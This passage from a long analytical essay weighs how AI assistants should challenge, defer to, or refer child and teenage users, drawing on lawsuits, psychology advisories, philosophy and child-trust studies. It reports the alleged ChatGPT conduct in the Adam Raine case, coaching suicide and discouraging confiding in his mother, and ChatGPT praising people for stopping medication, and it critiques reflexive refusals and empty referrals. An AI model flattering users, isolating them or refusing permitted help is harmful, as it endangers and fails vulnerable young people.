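We can't tell from either number whether AI use caused the lower scores. People who dislike checking sources may turn to AI more, or age and education may affect both AI use and scores. Gerlich says experiments would be needed to establish the cause. Experiments on AI tutors come closer to doing that for schoolwork. The questions were about finding information and making decisions, so even a proven effect would be little evidence of how well a teenager can handle being ignored by friends.

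### Comfort and crisis

Therapists might object that people open up only to someone who accepts them. An anxious teenager who meets a cool, questioning assistant may leave before it helps. Jiao and colleagues reply that an assistant that absorbs a user's distress keeps the user stable but doesn't make them stronger. They borrow the writer Nassim Taleb's word "antifragile", which describes things that gain from stress.

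Bones gain from some loads and break under others, and the word doesn't settle whether a sceptical chatbot would strengthen or hurt a lonely 14-year-old. Jiao and colleagues accept that this is unknown, and plan interviews to find the point at which users take a challenge as dismissal. Teenagers may be more receptive to some criticism than this objection assumes. The objection is also weak against a reply that is warm but still expresses doubt about the belief, like the second one in the table.

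A second objection is that validating someone's feelings is standard practice in a crisis because it stops things from getting worse. Jiao and colleagues agree that validation eases distress, but deny that this relief is a measure of what is good for a young person's development. They compare validation to industrial automation, where operators lose a skill once a machine takes it over. In a real emergency, they would have the assistant override its neutral style and put calming the person first.

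The two situations are hard to tell apart because hopelessness and signs of panic, which are among the cues that would trigger the neutral style, are also signs of a crisis. Jiao and colleagues admit that the assistant could respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm if the classifier failed. Yet when they argue for a low trigger level, the only downside they consider is some lost rapport in low-stakes conversations. A cool reply to a suicidal teenager could do far more harm than that, which is a good reason to make replies more questioning without making them colder.

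### Challenge by asking

Nomisha Kurian, who studies child-safe AI at the University of Warwick, wants assistants to challenge children in a gentler way. *Designing Minds in Dialogue*, Kurian's poster for an April 2026 workshop that the Oxford Child-Centred AI Design Lab helped to organise, suggests how an assistant might talk with children up to the age of 8. The assistant would ask for reasons, pose "what if" questions, offer gentle contradictions, delay its answers and avoid rushing to correct the child. If a 7-year-old said that nobody at school liked them, but had earlier mentioned a birthday invitation, the assistant might wonder aloud why somebody had invited them. The proposal comes from a teaching approach for the early years, and Kurian offers no data on how it works with a chatbot.

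In *Introducing “Developmentally Aligned Design”*, Kurian (2025) agrees that designers shouldn't give children an assistant made for adults. Kurian describes tasks just beyond what a child can do alone, with hints that fade as the child improves. The assistant should be "a supportive guide, not a harsh taskmaster", a style that fits Bjork's warning better than a neutral one does.

Jiao and colleagues worry about too much AI empathy, while Kurian has warned of too little. The University of Cambridge's *AI Chatbots have shown they have an ‘empathy gap’* reports an earlier study in which Kurian cautioned that chatbots can sound caring while misunderstanding what a child feels or needs. The two worries are compatible, since an assistant can copy a child's sadness without understanding its cause. Kurian's recommendations include having the assistant tell children that it is a computer, not a person,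 and making sure it doesn't replace a safe adult as the one they confide in.

More questions and more correction can also conflict. An assistant that follows Kurian's approach asks many questions and corrects slowly, while one that follows the objectivity principle has to address the false belief. A few good questions may be enough to correct the 7-year-old's belief that nobody likes them. If they aren't, the child could finish the conversation still believing it, and Kurian's poster gives no rule for when the assistant should stop asking and say that the evidence doesn't support it.

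## The case for safety first and for handing over to adults

Some people think that when a 7-year-old believes nobody likes them, an assistant should direct the child to an adult as soon as it can, and shouldn't try to talk them out of the belief, even gently. A teacher can watch what happens at break time and talk to the other children, which the assistant can't do.

The position is clearest when there is physical danger. Suppose a 15-year-old has arranged to meet someone they know only from an online game, and asks the assistant for an excuse to give their mother. If an adult were planning the same meeting, the assistant might suggest a busy café and leave the decision to them. With the 15-year-old, it should give little weight to how badly they want to go. It should tell them flatly that the meeting is dangerous, refuse to write the excuse, and urge them to tell their mother.

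Here the assistant defers to the mother, not the child. Whether she forbids the meeting or drives her child there and sits at the next table, the assistant should accept her decision. Defenders of this position need only believe that a responsible adult who knows the child usually has better judgement than the assistant.

### What the psychologists argue

The American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional body for psychologists in the United States, issued two health advisories in 2025 that support much of this. In the June advisory, on AI and adolescents, the APA warned that adolescents may mistake a chatbot's simulated empathy for real understanding and then trust it too much, especially if it presents itself as a friend or mentor (quoted in Gallagher, 2025, *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being*). The APA wanted AI for adolescents to have more protective settings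 than AI for adults. When adolescents ask about health, the AI should remind them to contact a school counsellor, a paediatrician or another suitable adult, according to Kaminske's summary in *AI and Adolescent Well-Being*.

The American Psychological Association's November advisory, *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), covers people of all ages who use chatbots for mental health. It contrasts therapists, who learn when to support a patient and when to challenge them, with chatbots designed to agree. The APA shares Jiao and colleagues' worry about soothing replies, but they want to train the assistant on principles from therapy, while the APA sees no consensus that chatbots are qualified even to give advice in most cases. A chatbot usually has only the text, while a therapist can hear a shaky voice and might remember that the 14-year-old with the unanswered message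 fell out with the same friends last spring.

Mitchell Prinstein, then the APA's chief of psychology, told a Senate subcommittee in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) that the brain regions behind the craving for attention and approval mature rapidly at puberty. The region that controls impulses and weighs risks isn't fully mature until the mid-20s. A teenager may therefore want a chatbot's praise more than an adult does and be less able to resist it.

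If that is right, it is a reason to limit flattery, but it doesn't establish an age cutoff. Prinstein dates adolescence from about 10 to 25, so the argument also applies to a 22-year-old, and few people would want an assistant to refer a 22-year-old to a parent. The June advisory also said that advice for a 12-year-old may not suit a 16-year-old.

Prinstein's claims about trust are weaker. He told the senators that, according to emerging research, children and adolescents are more likely to confide in AI than in adults they trust, and to believe AI over their own parents and teachers. He cites two works for this, a study of social media and mental health and advice for parents and teachers of very young children. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, however, far more young people said they would take a personal problem first to a trusted adult than to a chatbot.

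A minority of pupils do seem to prefer the chatbot. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Prinstein later surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one state and found that roughly two to four in every classroom would rather interact with an AI than with another child. In a class of 25, that is 8% to 16%. He also said that pupils were using chatbots for reasons they wouldn't share with parents or teachers. Handing over to adults would matter most for these pupils, but they would probably resist it most.

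### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine's case did the most to bring this argument to the public. Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and in September his father testified at the same hearing as Prinstein. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes it as the first major hearing by US lawmakers on the safety of chatbots.

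The family alleges in their complaint that ChatGPT coached Adam to kill himself and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In a court filing that November, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

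Both accounts could be true, since an assistant can recommend a helpline in one message and discourage a teenager from talking to a parent in the next. Even on OpenAI's account, the referrals went only to Adam, who had to act on them. Supporters of handing over to adults would say the company should have alerted someone else after the first few. OpenAI has since introduced alerts to parents. We can't tell from one case with disputed facts whether an alert would have saved him, or how often referrals fail like this.

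The Raines filed their suit in San Francisco, and many other families have sued there since. In February 2026, a judge in that court agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits over suicide and other self-harm, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). On 1 December, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported 33 coordinated suits. The families still don't know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*).

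### Keeping minors out altogether

Some campaigners conclude that minors shouldn't have open-ended companion chat. Common Sense Media advised in 2025 that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. The GUARD Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors.

One argument for exclusion is that nobody can rely on the companies to make these products safe. Hawley ended the September hearing by saying that the companies "cannot be trusted with this power", according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children*. One mother had testified that her son downloaded Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, when the app store rated it suitable for ages 12 and up. Within months, she said, he was having daily panic attacks and had withdrawn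 from the family. Character.AI has since closed open-ended chat to minors.

Prinstein, who asks for safer design rather than a ban, argues that every hour a teenager spends with a chatbot is an hour not spent learning to get on with people. A teenager who finds friendships hard may retreat to the chatbot after a quarrel, get less practice, and find the next quarrel harder. The studies of adolescents he cites found that those who use AI for companionship are lonelier, but the studies measured both at the same time, so the loneliness may have come first. Teenagers might also have spent the time watching television rather than with other people.

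Keeping young users off AI companions would at least spare designers from deciding how firmly a companion should contradict a lonely 13-year-old. But it requires distinguishing companions from assistants, and a general assistant can be both. A 14-year-old getting help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* may write "I know how Juliet feels", and the next reply could turn homework help into companion chat.

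Common Sense Media's proposals have been less sweeping than its advice. It sponsored a California bill, AB 1064, that would have kept companion chatbots from minors only if they were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. The governor vetoed it. Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure on chatbots, which they dropped after other child-safety groups objected, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). Common Sense Media had earlier rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for mental health support, but when OpenAI launched a teenage mode, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, welcomed the idea of a separate experience for minors.

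OpenAI argues in *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) that keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared for a technology that will shape their lives. It compares this to keeping an earlier generation off search engines until 18. It also reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week.

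This is a good argument against a ban on all AI, but a weaker one against a ban on companions. A teenager who asks about both photosynthesis and being hated counts towards the nine in ten, so the figure doesn't show how many also use ChatGPT as a confidant. The comparison with search engines fits factual questions much better than it fits confiding. OpenAI partly concedes the point by saying that ChatGPT shouldn't replace real-world relationships. To defend emotional conversations as well, it would need evidence that having them with ChatGPT leaves teenagers better off than not doing so.

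### When the adult at home is the danger

Handing a young user over to an adult works only if the adult is safe. Suppose a 13-year-old writes that they are afraid to go home because their father hits them when he drinks. An assistant that replies "talk to a parent", or a system that alerts the father, could put the child in more danger. The American Psychological Association acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people whose homes are unsafe or who have few trusted adults.

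In his written answers to senators, *“Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots” Questions for the Record*, Prinstein (2025) proposes different responses to three situations. If a teenager relies too heavily on a chatbot, parents could get a general notice, such as that use was well above average this week, without seeing the conversations. If the teenager is in acute crisis, the system should connect them directly to a human crisis service. He thinks AI can't handle disclosures of things like abuse, so a qualified person should review the case and respond.

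His third route is the right one for the 13-year-old, but it is the most expensive, because the company has to pay trained people to read such messages at all hours, work out which disclosures are serious and decide whom to contact. Without those people, the assistant can still avoid assuming that the trusted adult is a parent. It can ask whether there is a trusted adult outside the home, such as an aunt or a school nurse, and offer a child-protection helpline. This takes at least one question before the referral, so a rule that sends young users to their parents as fast as possible would be a bad one.

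### What teenagers say once they expect an alert

Even in a safe home, a teenager who knows that the assistant may alert a parent might stop telling it things. Doctors have the same problem, which researchers have studied for decades.

In *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care*, Ford, Millstein and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian high-school students. Some heard the doctor promise confidentiality, and others heard a doctor who didn't mention it. The promise raised the share willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health from 39% to 46.5%, and the share willing to see that doctor again from 53% to 67%. Among students who heard an absolute promise, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% of those who heard a promise with exceptions.

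The effect may be much larger when losing privacy means that parents are told. Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002), in *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services*, surveyed 950 girls under 18 at family-planning clinics in Wisconsin. 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinic's services, or delay tests or treatment for infections, if the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted prescription contraceptives.

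Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on how many teenagers they silence. Suppose 100 teenagers in serious danger would confide in an assistant that never alerts anyone, and it persuades 40 of them to tell someone who can help. With alerts, the system spots 80% of those who confide and brings in a parent who helps. If a fraction *q* stop confiding and get no help at all, alerts reach more teenagers as long as

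80 × (1 − *q*) > 40

so they come out ahead unless more than half stop. In the Californian study, disclosure was about 16% lower without the promise than with it. A loss of that size would leave alerts ahead by 67 teenagers to 40. A loss of 59% would put them behind, by 33 to 40.

Neither study measured alerts from a chatbot, and both asked people what they would do rather than observing what they did. The Wisconsin girls were also thinking about contraception, which many teenagers will want to keep private even if they would accept a call home about suicide. An alert reserved for serious danger resembles the promise with exceptions, which put off far fewer students than the call home did girls in Wisconsin. This supports limiting alerts to serious danger and telling teenagers in advance what triggers them. The version of California's SB 1119 before the Assembly committee in July 2026 required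 a similar notice, telling children with linked accounts that the company may notify a parent.

Narrow alerts also limit false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 teenagers are in serious danger, and a system flags 90% of them and 2% of the rest, it sends 9 correct alerts and about 20 mistaken ones. Each mistaken alert may teach a teenager, and probably their friends, to keep quiet next time. Torney and Radesky also warn that parents may feel falsely safe if alerts arrive late or not at all.

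### Refusals and empty referrals

Young people often go to a chatbot because they don't want to go to an adult. The paediatrician Jenny Radesky told senators that children turn to AI when they are lonely, don't know whom to talk to or fear being judged, according to Fox News' *OpenAI faces lawsuit over ChatGPT triggering user's 'delusional spiral'*. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. If an assistant refuses to discuss these problems, some young people will tell a person instead, which is the aim of the refusal. Others will try a less careful chatbot or an online forum, or use the same assistant without logging in.

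None of the advisories or testimony gives a figure for how many do each. Prinstein reports that 10% to 20% of children under 13 use generative AI on their devices, although the platforms are supposed to exclude them, so rules that shut young users out clearly miss many of them. A refusal is easier to justify when the answer would be dangerous, because it at least delays a user who goes elsewhere. When a 14-year-old asks whether their friends hate them, a refusal denies them a candid answer and protects them from very little.

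A referral can also be a polite way of not answering. A company is unlikely to be sued over "Please talk to a trusted adult," and its assistant can easily repeat the sentence, but a 16-year-old who has read it ten times will probably skip it. A more useful referral would address whatever stops the teenager from talking to someone. The assistant could ask whom they would least dread telling, help them write the first text message, and check later in the conversation whether they sent it.

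Deferring to adults about what a child should do is also different from deferring to them about facts. Suppose a father tells his 13-year-old that depression is just laziness, and the child asks the assistant if that is true. An assistant that deferred to the father would have to agree or keep quiet. But in its June advisory, the APA asks for accurate health information as well as referrals, and a teenager who thinks they are just lazy has little reason to see a doctor. The assistant should tell them that depression is a treatable illness, and then help them find an adult to talk to, who may need to be someone other than their father.

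## The case for latitude that grows with maturity

Parents usually let a daughter choose her own clothes years before they let her decide when to come home at night. Some people want an assistant to hand over decisions in the same gradual way, with little change when the user turns 18. It would leave more decisions to a 17-year-old than to a 12-year-old, and would defer more to either of them about a haircut than about a tattoo.

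This latitude covers decisions and matters the user is well placed to know about. It doesn't cover facts in general, since a mature 16-year-old who thinks antibiotics cure flu is as wrong as a 9-year-old who thinks so. A defender of this view can therefore want the assistant to be equally candid with users of every age and still defer more to mature ones. In the example of the unanswered message, the assistant would tell both the 9-year-old and the 17-year-old that the lack of a reply proves little. It would then encourage the 9-year-old to talk to a grown-up at home, and let the 17-year-old decide whether to ask the friends or wait.

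Stakes matter as well as maturity. Say a user has a probability *p* of being right about a decision, obstructing a good decision costs *C*, and letting a bad one through costs *H*. Going along with the user does less harm on average when

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *C*)

Suppose overriding a user who is right does 5 units of harm. If going along with a user who is wrong also does 5, the assistant should go along whenever the user is more likely to be right than wrong. If going along with a mistake would do 95 instead, the user has to be more than 95% likely to be right. A 16-year-old who is right nine times in ten would get their way in the first case but not in the second.

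The probability that a user is right, *p*, rises as they grow up. But many adults are right less than nine times in ten, and few people want an assistant to obstruct those adults. Philosophers disagree about what else separates a minor from an adult.

### Why anyone may overrule a teenager

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued in a 1980 essay that young people have a "right to an open future". Adults hold some of a child's rights in trust until the child is old enough to use them. These rights can be violated in advance, as when someone cuts off the legs of a baby who can't walk yet. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), an article on Feinberg's essay, points out that the trustee protects these rights partly from the child's own choices. So a parent might stop a 13-year-old from giving up reading, because the adult they become will want to read.

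In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), Millum objects that Feinberg never settles how open the future must be. In one place Feinberg wants "as many open opportunities as possible", and in another only "certain key options". The first seems to demand too much, since a pupil with room for four subjects gives up some options whichever four they pick. The second needs a further principle to identify the key options, and Feinberg doesn't supply one. Millum also doubts that a person's future choices can limit what we may do now, since you may take a pen a man lends you today even if he would refuse tomorrow.

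Schapiro argues in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003) that a tendency to choose badly can't justify overruling anyone. Adults who can't read, for example, are free to refuse lessons. Minors differ, on this account, because their choices aren't fully their own. Schapiro compares them to a severely depressed friend who decides to quit a job they normally enjoy. Stopping the friend doesn't override their real will, because the illness is behind the decision. Similarly, a young child isn't yet fully themselves, because their impulses are still stronger than any settled view of what matters. Adults should treat the child's opinion as a proposal, which they have to consider but needn't accept.

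In *What is a child?*, Schapiro (1999) suggested that young people gain authority over one area of life at a time, which fits growing latitude almost exactly. A footnote in the 2003 article revises this view, giving adults authority over minors as a class and treating how well a particular minor chooses only as a guide to using it. A 16-year-old might have the same freedom on either account, but on the later one it is granted by adults rather than held by right.

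Franklin-Hall (2013), in *On Becoming an Adult*, replies that this describes small children better than teenagers. Many adults take foolish risks, are still searching for themselves or have never questioned the values they grew up with. A test hard enough to exclude most 16-year-olds would exclude many adults too. Franklin-Hall concludes that a person's stage of life matters in itself. Young people can wait a few years to take charge of their lives and still have a whole life to lead, whereas the same restrictions at 40 would interrupt the life a person is already leading. A parent may therefore be stricter with a 16-year-old than with a 22-year-old, even if the younger one is more mature. In the formula, youth lowers *C*, though Franklin-Hall wouldn't reduce respect for adults to one more cost.

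Adults have this permission only if they reasonably expect the restriction to benefit the teenager and everyone knows it will end. Franklin-Hall would let them stop a teenager from quitting school for a music career, because enough other good lives remain open, but he wouldn't let them violate the teenager's deepest moral or religious convictions. A teenager who doesn't have long to live should get adult freedom sooner.

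Laura Dekker is a hard case for all of these views. In 2009, aged 13, she planned to become the youngest person to sail around the world alone. A Dutch court put her under the supervision of child-protection officials, another let her go the following year, and she finished in January 2012. Anderson and Claassen use her story in *Sailing Alone* (2012) to set out a dilemma. Fairness seems to require letting anyone do what they are competent to do, but that ignores the fact that childhood is a distinct stage of life with an end date. They describe a "regime of childhood", a package in which minors have less freedom but also less liability, and parents have a duty to supervise them. They conclude that people shouldn't be able to qualify early for adulthood by passing a test that ignores age.

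Franklin-Hall, like Anderson and Claassen, gives reasons to keep the step at 18 that defenders of gradual latitude want to remove. A defender can answer that a fixed age of majority still allows freedom to grow before it. The legal scholar Clare Ryan describes how the law came to work this way over the twentieth century, with liberty and responsibility increasing in stages up to the age of majority. This reply is sound, but it concedes that some step remains. A better answer is that these philosophers are mostly asking who may stop a teenager from doing something. A court could keep Dekker in port, but an assistant could only argue with her or refuse to help her plan the route.

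### Whether disagreement is paternalistic

Telling a 16-year-old "I think that's a mistake, and here's why" doesn't override their decision, though it may sound paternalistic, because they can read the reasons and go ahead anyway. Schapiro assumes that you may try to talk the depressed friend out of quitting, and sees a moral problem only if you then trick or force them.

Howard Cohen, who argued in 1980 for giving minors the same rights as adults, thought they should have advisers to help with decisions, much as adults consult lawyers. According to Schapiro, the young person could decline the help. An assistant that says what it thinks and then lets the young user decide would be quite close to Cohen's adviser.

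Persuasion can be paternalistic if there is compulsion behind it. In one of Schapiro's examples, a father explains to his 2-year-old why the thin pyjamas won't keep her warm, but will insist on the thick ones if she isn't convinced. He is being paternalistic even if she agrees at once. Similarly, if an assistant asks a 15-year-old polite questions about their essay plan but won't help until they change it, the questions are part of the pressure. Repeating an objection for the tenth time, when the user has already considered it, is also a form of pressure.

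Some interference aims to improve what people believe rather than what they do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman named this epistemic paternalism in 1991. Courts, for example, often keep a defendant's earlier convictions from the jury because jurors might give them too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, who defended the practice in a 2013 book, defines it as interfering with people's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to make them better informed. He thinks it is justified if the evidence suggests that it will very probably leave some people better informed and nobody worse informed, and if other reasons, such as privacy, don't count against it.

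By that definition, plain disagreement isn't epistemic paternalism, because it gives the user more information. Withholding the answer to 3x + 5 = 20 so that a student will work it out does count, unless the student asked for hints only. So does answering the 9-year-old without mentioning that one friend may be annoyed. That omission probably fails Ahlstrom-Vij's test, since some children who get such a reply will have an annoyed friend, and they will be worse informed. Replacing an answer with a referral could fail for the same reason.

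Respect for teenagers' growing independence is therefore a reason for an assistant to withhold less from them and steer them less as they get older, but not to disagree with them less.

### Being disbelieved for being young

Disagreement can still wrong someone if it comes from prejudice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives someone's word less credit than it deserves because of a stereotype. Burroughs and Tollefsen argue in *Learning to Listen* (2016) that this happens to children as a class. Their evidence comes mainly from legal settings, where they think adults underrate children's reliability as witnesses.

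An assistant could easily discount what a child says because of the child's age. Suppose a 12-year-old writes that a teacher mocks them in front of the class, and the assistant replies that the teacher was probably only joking. If it would have believed a 35-year-old who wrote the same about a manager, it has doubted the child without knowing anything more about the facts. The classifier that Jiao and colleagues propose treats catastrophic language as a sign of distorted thinking. It might make this mistake often, since some 12-year-olds who use such language are describing real catastrophes.

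Judging a child to be less reliable than an adult is not always prejudice, though. Young witnesses may do worse than adults under some kinds of questioning, and a careful listener should allow for that. Courtroom evidence is also a weak guide to how adults listen to children at home, or how a chatbot responds to them.

An assistant can usefully separate what the user saw from what they concluded. If a user says "They all laughed when I sat down", the assistant should normally accept this, whatever the user's age, because it has no other witness. "They all hate me" is an inference, which the assistant can question without doubting the user's honesty. Burroughs and Tollefsen want adults to be "responsible hearers", who help a child to give a good account. The assistant could do this by asking what happened just before the laughter.

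### Legal models

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child defines a child as anyone under 18, unless the law sets an earlier age of majority. Most countries have ratified it, but the United States has not (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Children's Rights*). Article 5 requires governments to respect parents' role in guiding their children in a way that fits the children's "evolving capacities". The *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says the phrase means that minors are "gradually gaining maturity and the capacity to exercise their rights independently from adults".

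Article 12 gives young people who can form their own views the right to express them on all matters that affect them. Those views should carry weight according to the person's age and maturity. Article 13 gives them the freedom to seek and receive information of all kinds. Governments may restrict that freedom by law on certain grounds, such as public health, but the article doesn't vary it by age. Articles 5 and 12 therefore support latitude that grows with maturity, while article 13 supports candour with users of any age. None of these articles gives an AI company a parent's authority. The Convention binds governments, and article 5 leaves guidance to parents and others responsible for the child.

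English law has a test for whether a young person can make a particular decision. In 1980 the health department advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, challenged the advice in court. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against her by three to two in 1985. Lord Scarman wrote that the parental right to decide yields once a young person has enough understanding and intelligence to make up their own mind on the matter. Doctors assess this separately for each decision, so a 14-year-old may be able to consent to a filling but not to heart surgery.

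Teenagers in England have less secure a right to refuse treatment than to consent to it. In the early 1990s the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a competent minor's refusal, and it did so for a 16-year-old with anorexia.

American courts have considered similar questions. National Geographic describes a 1987 Tennessee case about Sandra Cardwell, who had seen an osteopath for back pain without her parents' permission when she was 17 years and 7 months old. The state's supreme court accepted that a mature minor could consent to treatment. National Geographic's definition of competence includes being able to understand and reason about a decision and apply one's values to it.

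An assistant is less able than a doctor to judge a young person's maturity. It could test a user's understanding by asking what might go wrong, but the user could copy the answer from somewhere else. An articulate 13-year-old may also sound more mature than a shy 17-year-old who writes short messages, so giving latitude based on how people write would favour confident writers over sensible ones.

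UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* uses the Convention to set ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy, transparency, and support for young people's best interests and development. Its third version, published in 2025, pays more attention to AI companions. None of the ten headings covers when an assistant should challenge or defer to a young user, and the requirements for safety and development could conflict in a single conversation. Sending every worried 15-year-old to a parent might keep them safer, but helping them handle a quarrel themselves might do more for their development.

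Young people may also get less guidance from their parents than article 5 calls for. In UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), the young people surveyed were over three times as likely as their parents or caregivers to use AI. One in ten asked it for advice about things that worried them.

*Beyond algorithms* (Vosloo and Aptel, 2025), a UNICEF article, draws attention to chatbots' persuasive power. Privacy International's summary of the article reports UNICEF's concern that chatbots are more sycophantic than people and may heavily shape young people's beliefs and sense of identity. This concern complicates the case for giving young users more latitude as they mature. Suppose a 15-year-old decides to leave the swimming team after an assistant has spent three weeks praising every reason for leaving. If the assistant then defers to the decision,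 it is partly deferring to its own earlier influence. In Schapiro's terms, the choice may be less the teenager's own than it looks.

### Two requests from a 16-year-old

Suppose a 16-year-old writes, "I'm dropping chemistry and keeping art. Write the email to my head of year." The assistant should mention that many medical and veterinary courses require chemistry, ask if that matters to them, and write the email. The user knows which lessons they dread or look forward to. A mistake would be annoying, but they could probably reverse it within a few weeks, and the school and parents can still object.

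An assistant that strictly protected the 16-year-old's future options might withhold the email until the student reconsidered. But keeping chemistry would mean giving up art, which closes off other careers. Someone who wants assistants to challenge younger users more might have the assistant suggest listing pros and cons first. Offering this seems harmless, but requiring it before providing the email would be paternalistic. A 30-year-old who had gone back to college should get much the same reply, so giving users more latitude as they mature makes almost no difference here.

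The second request is harder. The same 16-year-old takes tablets for epilepsy and writes, "I haven't had a fit for a year and these make me foggy, so I'm stopping tonight." The assistant should believe them about the fogginess but tell them plainly not to stop tonight, because stopping suddenly can bring on dangerous seizures and the tablets may be why they have gone a year without fits. An assistant can handle this badly, as ChatGPT did after the flattering update, when it praised people for coming off their medication.

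Still, wanting a clearer head is reasonable, and a doctor may be able to change the dose or the drug. The assistant can defer to that aim while opposing the plan, for example by helping the user describe the fogginess to their doctor. Again, it should give a 30-year-old nearly the same first reply.

The assistant should treat the two users differently if they answer, "I understand the risk and I'm stopping anyway." A competent 30-year-old may refuse treatment, so the assistant should explain which activities are now dangerous, such as driving or swimming alone, say when to get emergency help, and stop arguing. It should give the 16-year-old the same safety information, but also ask who at home knows and press the teenager to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before missing a dose. This follows the English courts, which protect a teenager's refusal less than an adult's. People who put safety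 first would want the assistant to involve a parent from the first message, whereas an assistant that gives more latitude with maturity first tries to settle the matter with the teenager.

### Questions of fact

People who agree about all these principles could still choose different positions because they expect different answers to four questions:

- Whom do young people believe? If a 9-year-old keeps trusting a chatbot that has often been wrong, its mistakes do more damage, and there is a better case for extra correction or for bringing in an adult. If children drop unreliable sources as readily as adults do, a single standard looks more attractive.
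- How do they respond to contradiction? More challenge would backfire if 13-year-olds mostly dug in or left. If they take correction well but need help to weigh it, the assistant should disagree openly and explain more.
- What does agreeable AI do to its users? Extra protection for the young needs evidence that flattery harms them more than it harms adults, or that they recover from it less easily.
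- Can an assistant know a user's age? A separate mode for minors needs only to tell which side of 18 someone is on, but growing latitude needs much finer judgements. An estimate that is often wrong by three years could usually tell a 9-year-old from a 30-year-old, but it would be nearly useless for telling a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old, and even a correct birthday wouldn't show how mature either of them was.

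## How children judge sources and revise beliefs

Psychologists use "informant" for any person or device that tells someone something, and "selective trust" for the habit of believing some informants over others. Most experiments on selective trust involve children aged 3 to 6, who are too young to type a message to an AI assistant about a problem with their friends. The results are still relevant to older children, because a 9-year-old probably has any skill that most 4-year-olds have.

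### Choosing between two informants

The standard experiment comes from *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004). In a typical version, a child watches two adults name things the child already knows. One adult calls a brush a "brush" and the other calls it a "plate". After a few rounds, the adults name something unfamiliar to the child, such as part of a garden sprinkler. One calls it a "dax" and the other a "wug", and the researcher asks the child what it is called. The child's only clue is which adult named the familiar things correctly, and a child who ignores that clue will side with the accurate adult about half the time.

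Koenig and colleagues tested 3- and 4-year-olds with one accurate adult and one inaccurate adult. Children who could consistently say which adult had been right or wrong later preferred the accurate adult's new words, while the others showed no preference.

Real people are seldom always right or always wrong, so Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, varied how often each adult made mistakes over four familiar objects. Here is how often children then accepted the new word from the more accurate adult:

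| Accuracy of the two adults | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

A single mistake by the more accurate adult reduced the 3-year-olds to guessing. Some of them objected that both adults were "not very good" at answering. The 4-year-olds seem to have kept a rough count, since in a second experiment they also favoured the words of an adult who was right 75% of the time over those of one who was right 25% of the time. The first experiment had about 20 children of each age, so its percentages are imprecise, but the general finding is well established. *How Children Learn from Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) reviewed 63 papers with 6,525 participants and found selective word learning even in the youngest groups.

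This gives some support to using one standard for all ages, because it counts against the idea that a 9-year-old believes whatever a machine says. But the children could catch the mistakes only because they already knew what a brush was. Neither the 9-year-old with the unanswered message nor an adult can tell whether "yes, they hate you" is a mistake.

Children often miss a source's mistakes because they lack knowledge rather than suspicion. Suppose an assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong, and an adult notices six of the mistakes while a child notices two. Even if both keep perfect count of the mistakes they notice, the adult will think the assistant is 94% accurate and the child will think it is 98% accurate. Someone who wants assistants to correct children more can argue from that gap without assuming that children are gullible.

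Children also care whether an informant is nice. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 51 studies of 3- to 6-year-olds. Knowledge and good social traits each had a medium-to-large effect on whom children trusted. When the informant who knew more had worse social traits, 3-year-olds showed no preference for knowledge, while 4- to 6-year-olds consistently preferred the informant who knew more.

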